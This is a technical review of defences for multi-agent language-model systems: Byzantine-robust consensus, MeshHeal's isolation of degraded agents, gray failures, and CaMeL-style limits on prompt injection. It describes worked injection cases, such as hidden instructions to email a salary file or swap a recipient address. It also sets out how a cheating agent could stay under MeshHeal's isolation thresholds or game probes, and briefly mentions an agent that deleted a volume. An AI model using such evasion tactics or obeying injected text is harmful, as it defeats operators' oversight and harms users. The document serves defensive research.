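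The method's benefit varied between tests. The table gives average accuracy in fully connected groups of seven, before and after the agents communicated:

| Test | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions, one adversary | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
| 100 mathematics problems, one adversary | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Competition mathematics, three adversaries | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

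In the competition test, the honest agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol and answered every problem correctly before they communicated. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, their accuracy fell to 93%. The method prevented most of the damage, but the agents would have been more accurate without communicating. Small open models benefited more. On 500 mathematics problems, the stronger ones improved from 68% to 72% and the weaker ones from 42% to 55%.

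This protection takes 91 model calls per question with seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven calls for a simple vote. The method also does not track an agent's quality across tasks or exclude one that keeps failing, because it starts afresh with each question.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, in groups of seven and nine agents. It was easy to spot because it sent answers to a different question, which usually look wrong to anyone who tries to solve the problem. An adaptive attacker would send a plausible wrong answer, perhaps one that the scoring model already tended to score highly. If agents exchanged longer explanations, the attacker could also include a prompt injection telling the receiver to give a high score.

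In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), one set of agents writes answers and another set, the evaluators, scores every answer on five criteria, such as factual and logical consistency. The system combines the scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the evaluators' scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 14, 15 and 16 points and two dishonest ones give it 0, the average is 9 but the median is 14. The method needs a majority of the evaluators to be honest. Like a simple vote, it offers little protection if the honest evaluators all overlook the same mistake.

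### When language models have to agree among themselves

In these designs, ordinary software combines the answers, at least in part. Two experiments tested whether language models can reach agreement only by exchanging messages.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a starting number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of the honest agents' numbers within 50 rounds. No agent had a reason to prefer one number over another. Every agent saw all the proposals, so if none were Byzantine, a simple program could reach agreement after one exchange by always choosing the lowest number.

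Even without any Byzantine agents, the language models reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four agents to 33.3% in groups of 16. Warning the agents that some members might be malicious, although none were, also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

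Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Even one sharply reduced the rate of agreement, although the classical bound would allow three in a group of 11. The groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. The stopping rule may have contributed, because a run ended only when two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, and Byzantine agents could withhold their votes. With four Byzantine agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop in the same round. A stalled group is usually safer for an operator than one that agrees on a harmful action, but stalling still gives an attacker an easy way to stop the work.

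These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable procedure exists. The models were improvising instead of following one. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested adding part of a classical procedure in software. They used 15 honest agents running a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for which the bound allowed up to seven Byzantine agents. With six, the unaided agents did not agree in any of 30 runs, even when they had 30 rounds.

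Anand and Pappas then filtered the proposals before the honest agents saw them. To tolerate up to B Byzantine agents, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest numbers. Suppose seven agents, two of them Byzantine, propose 0, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24 and 50. The filter removes 0, 18, 24 and 50, leaving 20, 21 and 23. The remaining numbers always fall within the range of the honest agents' proposals, whatever the two Byzantine agents propose. With this filter, the honest agents agreed in nearly 100% of runs.

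The operator does not need to know the exact number of Byzantine agents. A filter that allowed for six produced agreement in every run when there were actually none, two or four. Without the filter, agents agreed in only 60% of runs even when none were Byzantine, so the filter also helped honest agents converge. These comparisons used ten runs each, but the differences were large.

The filter kept working even with more Byzantine agents than the bound allows, probably because the attackers were predictable. They were instructed to push towards the extremes, which are the values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest range could evade it. Byzantine agents in both experiments also had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not send different messages to different agents, the tactic that makes three members insufficient.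 Both experiments used small models, and larger ones may coordinate better.

When agents must agree on a number, such as a price or a deadline, these results favour having the models propose values and ordinary software run the agreement procedure. Plans and written answers are harder to agree on because they have no natural highest and lowest values to remove. Self-Anchored Consensus instead scores each answer and removes the lowest-scoring ones, but the scoring depends on the judgement of the same models whose mistakes the group is supposed to correct.

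## MeshHeal: isolating a degraded agent and readmitting it

Self-Anchored Consensus starts afresh with each question, so an agent whose work has got worse stays in the group. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that tracks each agent's performance over time. Neighbouring agents check each piece of work before the network uses it, and an agent whose scores stay low receives no more work until it improves. In tests, this kept accuracy steady at less than half the cost of the closest rival. However, the simulated failures were severe, and no agent was trying to cheat.

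### Gray failure

Suppose a configuration mistake switches one of a company's invoice-reading agents to a much weaker model. The agent still replies within seconds and in the right format, but more of its answers are wrong. Engineers often monitor a component through its heartbeat, a short message it sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. This agent's heartbeat stays normal because sending it does not require reading invoices correctly.

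*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studies such cases in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one of a system's users observes a problem that the system's own monitor does not detect. In one incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, but their heartbeats reached the monitor by a route that avoided the faulty connection, and no one acted until customers complained. The paper recommends pooling observations from many components, since each has information about only part of the system.

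Agents have had gray failures too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change made on 26 March 2026 that was supposed to make Claude Code discard its old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn as well. The agent kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users noticed it was forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

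Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an earlier case in which a routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Review within a task

Each agent in MeshHeal consists of a language model and a controller, which is ordinary software that exchanges messages with neighbouring agents. MeshHeal has no central orchestrator. Every agent has a list of abilities, such as spatial reasoning or arithmetic, and passes on the parts of a task that need other abilities.

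In one test, agents had to name the shape drawn by a set of coordinates. An agent called A5, which the researchers had degraded, wrote a fluent answer describing a hexagon with six corners. The coordinates contained only three distinct points. MeshHeal handles such an output as follows:

1. A neighbour with the relevant ability scores the output three times on a scale from 0 to 1, and the controller takes the median.
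2. If the median is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores disagree strongly, two neighbours form a committee. They score the output separately, read each other's explanations and score it again. For the hexagon, they first gave 0.0 and 0.5, then both gave 0.0.
3. If the average of the second scores is above 0.40, the output stands. Otherwise both reviewers write corrections, and one reviewer combines them. Here the correction described a triangle, and the next agent completed the task correctly.

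The low score stays on A5's record even though the network corrected the answer.

The disagreement rule probably makes little difference. It requires a standard deviation of at least 0.55, and the largest possible value for three scores between 0 and 1 is about 0.58. The rule therefore adds a committee only when one score is close to 0 and the other two are close to 1.

Reviewers distinguished healthy agents from degraded ones well, giving their outputs average scores of 0.89 and 0.08, respectively. Correcting the answers was harder, and the committees fixed 15 of 32 wrong final answers and made one of 32 right ones wrong. Even so, removing the correction step lowered accuracy during degradation from 90.0% to 84.4% on one set of questions.

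### The record across tasks

One low score may only mean that a healthy agent made a mistake. The controller therefore compares each score with the average of healthy neighbours that recently did the same type of work. The difference is the agent's shortfall. The controller averages the last eight shortfalls and calculates

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

Here x is the agent's average shortfall, and m and p are the median and the 25th percentile of its neighbours' average shortfalls. The result measures how far the agent has fallen behind, relative to the normal variation among its neighbours. The minimum of 0.10 stops tiny differences from counting when the neighbours are nearly identical.

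| State | Treatment | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Receives work and can review others | z below 1.2 while watched |
| Watched | Receives work, but a committee checks every output | z of 1.2 or more while normal, or below 2.0 while isolated |
| Isolated | Receives no ordinary work, but still relays messages | z of 2.0 or more twice in a row |

Suppose an agent has matched its neighbours, which score about 0.9 with little variation, and then starts scoring 0.1. Each bad output has a shortfall of 0.8. After the first, the average shortfall over eight outputs is 0.1, so z is 1.0 and the agent stays normal. After the second, z is 2.0 and the agent is watched. After the third, z is 3.0 and the agent is isolated.

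An isolated agent needs work to produce new evidence, so after at least ten tasks, a neighbour sends it a suitable real task as a probe. A committee checks the result before the network uses it.

Comparing agents with their neighbours worked better than judging them by their own scores alone. With one pair of strong and weak models, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents. Comparison with neighbours isolated only the two degraded agents, both with that pair and with another.

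### One agent's decline and recovery

Chen and colleagues use three measures of self-healing in a group:

- **Detection delay** is the number of tasks from the start of an agent's degradation until the network isolates it.
- **Closure** means that the agent then stays isolated, apart from probes, until it recovers.
- **Reintegration delay** is the number of tasks from its recovery until it returns to normal for good.

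In one run of 630 mathematics tasks, A5 went through these stages:

| Task | Event |
|---|---|
| 127 | The researchers replace A5's model with a much weaker one |
| 129 | The network starts watching A5 |
| 132 | The network isolates A5, a detection delay of 5 tasks |
| 379 | The researchers restore the original model |
| 422 | A5 moves from isolated to watched |
| 430 | A5 returns to normal, a reintegration delay of 51 tasks |

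Over five runs, A5's detection delay averaged 8 tasks and its reintegration delay averaged 46. For A3, a second degraded agent, the delays averaged 12.4 and 45 tasks, respectively. Closure held for both agents in every run. Readmission is slower than isolation because probes are infrequent and the old bad scores take time to leave the average.

The researchers, not MeshHeal, restored A5's model. Until they did, the network only worked around the agent. A real deployment would also need to report each isolation to an operator, as with any failure that a spare covers.

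### Accuracy and cost

In the main test, six agents answered questions from three collections covering reasoning, mathematics and academic subjects. Halfway through, the researchers degraded two agents. Usage below is measured in tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy during degradation | Tokens per task during degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.1% | 83.9% | 51,000 |
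| Symphony | 82.7% | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 82.2% | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 80.0% | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 72.9% | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 78.7% | 42.4% | 15,000 |

Symphony, the strongest rival, runs three plans in parallel and votes on the result. MeshHeal's lead over Symphony came mostly from the academic questions, where MeshHeal scored 81.4% to Symphony's 74.2%. On the other two collections, the lead was about one point. In the test with recovery, the two systems were almost level after the first degradation, at 81.2% and 80.6%, though MeshHeal again used less than half as many tokens. The token savings are therefore better established than the accuracy gain. AutoGen did badly partly because one of the degraded agents was its manager, which took part in every task.

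Chen and colleagues also tested networks of 96, 288 and 576 agents, with a third of the agents degraded. MeshHeal isolated every degraded agent. In the largest network, accuracy was 81.4% when agents had about five neighbours each and 80.8% when every agent could contact every other. The researchers had arranged the sparser networks so that each agent had a qualified reviewer next to it. In a network that grew without such planning, some agents might have no neighbour qualified to review their work.

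The agents handled one task at a time, so these tests do not show whether the remaining agents could carry the extra load. Huang and colleagues describe an Azure incident in which the system removed a storage server that kept crashing, which put more pressure on the others until they also failed. A cautious designer might limit how many agents the network can isolate without outside help.

### Why the researchers swapped the models

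Researchers often simulate specialists by giving every agent the same model and a prompt that says which abilities it has. Chen and colleagues tested whether models can follow such an instruction. When they told GPT-4o mini that it was unreliable at certain abilities, its accuracy on those fell only from 74.4% to 67.5%. Its accuracy on the abilities it was supposed to keep also fell, from 70.8% to 66.7%. Across five models, accuracy on the supposedly unreliable abilities fell only 1.5 to 5.8 percentage points more than accuracy on the others.

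Routing mistakes are hard to detect when an agent can still do work outside its role. If the network sends a geometry problem to the wrong agent and gets the right answer anyway, the test counts it as a success.

The researchers therefore changed the model itself. A healthy agent used GPT-OSS-120B for its own abilities and Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model, for everything else. A degraded agent used only the small model. With this setup, the researchers knew exactly which agents were degraded and when, and a wrong route could lower the final score.

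The swap also made the failure easy to detect, because the small model had answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly in the prompt test. MeshHeal still found both degraded agents when the replacement was Gemma-3-4B, a somewhat better model, but many real declines are smaller than those caused by either swap.

### Declines that neighbours could miss

Because the denominator of z is at least 0.10, MeshHeal does not watch an agent until its average shortfall is at least 0.12 above its neighbours' median, and does not isolate it until the shortfall is at least 0.20 above. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction for Claude to write shorter answers, then found that it lowered results on one evaluation by 3%. If review scores fell by a similar amount, MeshHeal would probably never react.

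The comparison also fails if all the neighbours get worse together, because the standard for comparison drops too and the reviewers become less reliable. Chen and colleagues note that the neighbours have to remain representative of healthy performance. This is hard to guarantee when the agents rent the same model from the same company. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 rented model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, though it did not show that each one made the model worse.

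An outside check can help with shared changes. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit that needs only a few hundred requests to detect that a provider is using a different model for 10% of requests. The audit would not have caught Claude Code's lost reasoning, because that fault was in the software around the model.

MeshHeal scores each type of task separately, but a single result can change the state of the whole agent. MeshHeal could therefore readmit an agent that had become bad only at geometry after it did well on algebra probes. The tests did not cover this case because the degraded agents were worse at everything.

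### Agents that cheat

An attacker who knows the rules can stay in good standing while doing damage. Suppose neighbours average 0.89, and a dishonest agent matches them on seven of every eight tasks of one type but scores 0 on the eighth. Its average shortfall is 0.89 / 8, or about 0.11, which gives a z of 1.1, below the threshold for watching it. A reviewer may still catch the bad output, but the agent can keep trying and can choose which task to cheat on.

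An isolated agent can easily recognize probes because it receives no other work. It could answer them honestly until the network readmits it, then start cheating again.

*To trust or not to trust* (2025) calls good behaviour before an attack "trust camouflage" and argues that its own system would expose the tactic by checking each message as well as the sender's history. *DART* (2026) tests another reputation system against simulated attackers that corrupted between 60% and 100% of their outputs. It leaves open how the system would handle an attacker that deliberately stayed below the quarantine threshold.

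A dishonest reviewer in MeshHeal could get honest agents isolated by giving them low scores. It could also write a false correction, which enters the task without further review. In a sparse network, one neighbour sometimes fills both places on the committee. The tests included incompetent reviewers, since degraded agents could review others until the network detected them, but these reviewers did not deliberately target particular agents.

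Each agent's controller stores that agent's scores and state, and MeshHeal assumes that it is honest. This assumption is reasonable when one company runs all the controllers. If agents belong to different owners, an attacker could alter a controller to report that its agent is normal, so the neighbours would have to keep the record themselves.

### Designs modelled on the immune system

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, designed a system for agents built into everyday surroundings, such as a smart city. It borrows from dendritic cells, which help the immune system distinguish threats from normal activity. Each agent sorts what it observes about another into safe signals (S), signs of unexpected trouble such as nonsensical output (D), and known attack patterns such as prompt injection (P). Once it has enough evidence,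 it calculates a danger score:

k = (D + P − S) / (D + P + S)

The full formula gives each type of signal its own weight. The score runs from −1 (entirely safe) to 1 (entirely dangerous). A safe result adds mostly to a count of good behaviour, and a dangerous one mostly to a count of bad behaviour. Trust is the good count divided by the total. Agents then "gossip" by averaging their trust tables with those of randomly chosen peers, so that a warning can spread through the group.

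Old scores lose their influence in MeshHeal, whereas this design keeps all its evidence. Suppose both counts start at 1 and each assessment adds about 1 to one of them. After 100 good assessments, trust is about 0.99, and it would take 100 bad ones to lower it to 0.5. An agent with a long bad record would be just as slow to regain trust. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that the model performs poorly when conditions change, and propose giving old evidence less weight over time. That would help with recovery, but it would also help an attacker who behaves well for a while. Darabi and colleagues did not test readmission.

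The gossip rule is also weak because, as written, it gives a peer's table the same weight whether or not the agent trusts that peer, so a liar can spread false reputations. Darabi and colleagues leave the problem of attackers working together to future research.

The most useful MeshHeal experiment removed parts of the trust system while one malicious agent was present. Without trust records, the group identified that agent in 18% of runs, and the agent steered the group's decision in 65.4%. With each agent's own records, these figures were 73% and 15.2%, and with gossip they were 94% and 1.5%.

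Other results deserve less confidence. Two of the four rival systems, MADDPG and MAPPO, assume that agents behave reliably, so beating them when agents are faulty shows little. In a cooperative cooking game, almost all of the rival's scores with a faulty agent are a fixed fraction of its scores without one, usually exactly 0.6 or 0.7 after rounding. Separate measurements would normally vary more, so these figures look calculated rather than measured. The paper does not explain them, so they cannot support a claim about resilience.

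*Cowpox* (2025) uses the immune system as a model in a different way, to counter attacks that spread when agents share a harmful example and store it in their memories. A few protected agents release a "cure", another example that agents retrieve in place of the harmful one. With about 3% of agents under the defender's control, over 95% of infected agents recovered, although around 90% of all agents had been infected at some point. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) objects that such cures make agents' responses more alike and suppress the attack without truly restoring the agents.

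## CaMeL: limiting what injected instructions can do

MeshHeal looks for agents whose work has got worse. But an agent that is working normally can also do harm if it obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in something it reads. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It is designed on the assumption that language models will sometimes obey such instructions, and it restricts what can happen when they do. CaMeL gives firmer protection than a filter, but agents complete fewer tasks with it, mainly because they have to plan their work before reading anything.

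### Why models confuse data with instructions

Suppose a manager asks an agent to read the notes of the last meeting and email a colleague, Bob, the document he asked for. The notes contain the document's title and Bob's address. Someone else with access to the notes has added an instruction to also send the company's salary file to an outside address.

The orchestrator joins the manager's request and the notes into one sequence of tokens, and the model chooses its next action based on the whole sequence. Labels can mark where the notes begin and end, but the model processes the labels as tokens too, and nothing forces it to follow them. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on programs that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers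 can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but language models have no separate channel for untrusted text.

The model needs the notes to find out which document Bob wants, so telling it to ignore them would not work. It has to judge which sentences in the notes are information and which are commands from someone with no right to give them. Chu traces every surveyed attack on agents' tools to this kind of misplaced trust.

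Developers can defend against prompt injection by training models to prioritize the user's instructions, marking untrusted text more clearly, or filtering it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and so cannot guarantee security. In June 2026, a researcher from OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

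### How CaMeL handles the request

CaMeL divides the work between two language models, following a design that Willison proposed in 2023. The "privileged" model sees the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the notes. It writes the whole plan as a short program, something like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
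address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The "quarantined" model, here called the reader, answers the two questions about the notes. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the answers without showing them to the privileged model. The reader may well follow the line about the salary file, but it has no tools, so it cannot send anything, and the plan contains no step that sends a second email.

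The attacker could instead replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The plan would then run as written but send the document to the attacker. Willison's original design did not prevent this.

CaMeL's interpreter therefore attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from other values inherits their tags. In the example, `address` carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small program that checks the call and its tags, then allows or refuses it. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient is a known contact who may read the attachment. For any other recipient, CaMeL could ask the manager to approve the message.

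### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL's central guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls always follow a plan written only from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted text can supply values to the plan and affect which branches the agent takes, but it cannot add a step. The policies also guarantee that no tool call breaks the operator's rules.

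In the example, this protects against some changes to the notes but not others:

| What the attacker tries to do | Does CaMeL prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Make the agent send an extra email | Yes, because the plan has no such step |
| Replace Bob's address | Only if a policy restricts recipients |
| Make the agent send Bob a different document | Only if a policy stops Bob from receiving it |
| Make a summary of the notes false | No |
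| Steer the agent into another branch of the plan | No, unless a policy blocks the resulting action |

False summaries matter because people act on them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells the reader to produce an empty summary. The agent makes only the planned tool calls, but the user never learns what the other emails said. If a false summary described an invoice as genuine, the manager might order the payment personally.

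Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated the attack on branches in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their agent worked in a web browser, and its plans included a step for closing cookie notices. The agent clicked on an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the click led to a malicious site. Policies help little here because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

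Tags can also miss an attacker's influence. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the notes mention a deadline. If the notes don't mention one, the interpreter never runs the line that would have tagged the variable, so "no" looks trusted even though the notes determined it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies this weakness in CaMeL. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also finds that tags that follow data but not a plan's conditions are not always enough. CaMeL has a strict mode that tags conditions as well.

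The guarantee assumes that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the manager pastes an attacker's text into the request, the privileged model will read it. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Strict policies require people to approve more actions, and people who are asked too often may start to approve without looking.

### Task completion and cost

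Much of the evidence about CaMeL comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated versions of an office suite, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The original version had 629 security tests, and a later one has 949. Each test combines a task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injected text appears inside realistic emails and files. After each test, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated services, such as whether any money moved.

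Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences for agents running GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Filter on tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The figures for CaMeL are its published results, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks when there was no attack. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median task.

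Their own defence, a language model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results, also stopped every attack and completed more tasks than CaMeL. But they take this easy success as a sign that the benchmark's attacks are weak. The filter also has to recognize each attack, so an attacker who knows about it can try other wording, whereas no wording can add a step to a CaMeL plan.

CaMeL reduces task completion more in some setups than in others. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that with an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

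The restrictions seem to hinder newer models less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Stronger models also needed less protection from AgentDojo's attacks. In a multi-agent version of the benchmark, attacks on unprotected agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not make GPT-5.5 immune, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

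### When the plan depends on the data

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, agents failed most of the failed tasks because they had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if different data would require different actions. For example, an agent asked to complete today's items on a to-do list cannot know which tools it needs until it reads the list. By their count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

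A planner can prepare branches for the possibilities it foresees, but it cannot safely follow arbitrary instructions in a document, even when the user wants it to. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions and tasks that require the agent to adapt its plan. AgentDojo may therefore understate how much CaMeL would limit an agent in everyday use.

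A fixed plan can also make an agent less tolerant of ordinary faults. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a different machine or period. The requesting agent carried on because its program had no step to check that the data matched the request. The failure was silent, though a model reading the reply might have noticed it.

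In other cases the same rigidity could prevent harm. The agent at PocketOS decided to delete a volume after it ran into a credential problem. Under CaMeL, the privileged model would have written the plan before anyone knew of the problem, so the plan would probably not have included a deletion. The agent also could not have fixed the credential unless the plan had anticipated the error.

### Later ways to limit data and privileges

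**FIDES**, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time. The planner sees trusted results directly, while the system hides untrusted ones in variables. Labels record who may read each value and who may have influenced it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

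For influence, the system combines the lists instead, since all four people could have affected the summary.

FIDES can also reveal a small amount of untrusted information to the planner. Suppose a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can answer only yes or no, and the planner then decides whether to create the entry. An attacker can still cause an unwanted entry, but cannot fit a new instruction into a yes or no. An orchestrator could likewise give the planner a failure class such as "timeout" instead of the original error message.

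In the AgentDojo tests, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without policies, and never against FIDES with policies. With policies, FIDES completed 59.0% of office tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks using GPT-4o, while the ordinary agent without policies completed 75.0% and 93.3%. A stronger model, o1, raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. The researchers labelled data as untrusted if it was the kind that AgentDojo's attacks used. A real operator would have to decide what to distrust without knowing where attacks would come from.

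**CaMeLoT**, by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a security agent may disconnect a computer only with approval. CaMeL would check this when the agent tried to disconnect the computer, possibly after many other steps. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a state machine and tests a rule such as

Always(disconnected ⇒ approved)

on every path through it. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planner, which can then correct the plan. Because no tool has run yet, there is nothing to undo. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, for example that the agent resolves every ticket it opens. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

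**Computer use** requires much larger plans. Foerster and colleagues' privileged model had to plan for screens it could not see and include fallbacks for steps that might fail. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. With strong models, the protected agent kept up to 57% of an ordinary agent's performance.

**Groups of agents** need protection wherever one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked the group to send Julie a summary of job applications on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database that contained a prompt injection. The orchestrating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, so it also followed the injected instruction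 to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL has each agent send instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool. In the AgentDojo tests with groups of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate copies.

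**Privilege limits** restrict which tool calls an agent may make but let it keep reading results and changing its plan. In SecureClaw's comparison, SecureClaw and an earlier system of this kind, Progent, each completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. SecureClaw stopped 20 more attacks than Progent, but only CaMeL stopped every attack.

### SAFEFLOW: labels, logs and rollback together

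These designs mostly leave recovery to other software. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, tried to handle faults and tampering in one framework. Every user, agent and outside source has a trust level, where a lower number means more trust, and information takes the level of its source. The rules compare the information's level with that of the agent receiving it:

| Level of the information | What the agent may do |
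|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | Read it and act on it |
| Higher (less trusted) | Read it, but act on it only after a verifier approves |
| Lower (more sensitive) | Nothing, unless a verifier first removes the sensitive details |

SAFEFLOW also logs every action and message with its source, its destination and whether it finished. A graph records the dependencies between steps. If one step fails, the system signals the failure to the steps that depend on it, then rolls back or replans only the affected part. Locks stop two agents from changing the same resource at once.

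Combining labels with a log could help with recovery from an attack. If an operator later discovered that a web page was hostile, they could use the log to find which steps had relied on it.

The protection depends heavily on the verifier. In the tests, users and outside sources both started at level 3 and the agent at level 2, so the verifier had to distinguish a user's request from a hostile web page that had the same initial label. The verifier was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a prompt injection might work on it too. CaMeL's policies don't have this weakness because they are ordinary code.

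Sources can also earn trust by behaving well. A source's score starts as if the system had seen one good action and one bad one, and it must exceed 0.98 before the verifier may promote the source. If every action counts equally and the score is the share of good actions, a patient attacker could pass this threshold with 49 good actions in a row, which would bring the score to 50/51, or about 0.9804.

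Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW in three ways:

- **Deceptive screens.** In 332 scenarios, a model received a screenshot containing a trap and an instruction to carry out. Without SAFEFLOW, the ten models acted unsafely in 56% to 79% of scenarios. With it, none did, and they responded correctly in 92% to 99%.
- **Shared resources.** In 25 scenarios, between two and five agents had to work on the same resources without getting in each other's way. GPT-4.1 succeeded in one scenario without SAFEFLOW and in all 25 with it.
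- **Harmful requests.** On AgentHarm, a benchmark in which users ask agents to do harmful things, SAFEFLOW refused all 440 requests.

The same researchers designed the framework and the first two tests, and the results are close to perfect, so an independent test would be valuable. AgentHarm came from other researchers, but a system that refused every request would also get a perfect score on its harmful tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement with shared resources to locks and scheduling. None of the three tests separately measures whether the log and rollback help an agent recover from a fault.

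## Altered software and poisoned memory

CaMeL restricts what an agent can do with hostile text it reads during a task, but its protection depends on the agent's own software and the user's request being trustworthy. An attacker who alters that software, or plants a false fact in the agent's long-term memory, can affect every later task. In July 2025, someone altered the software of Amazon Q, Amazon's coding agent, and Amazon released the altered version to users.

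### How a destructive instruction reached Amazon Q's users

Many programmers use Amazon Q through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The extension's source code is in a public repository, and anyone can propose a change to it. An Amazon service called CodeBuild built proposed changes automatically. Building a program involves running some of its code, so a stranger's code could run in the same environment as the token that CodeBuild used to access the repository.

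According to a bulletin from AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, the attacker extracted this token from the build environment's memory. As at PocketOS, the token had more permissions than it should have. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the attacker used it to add malicious code to the repository, and that the next release automatically included that code.

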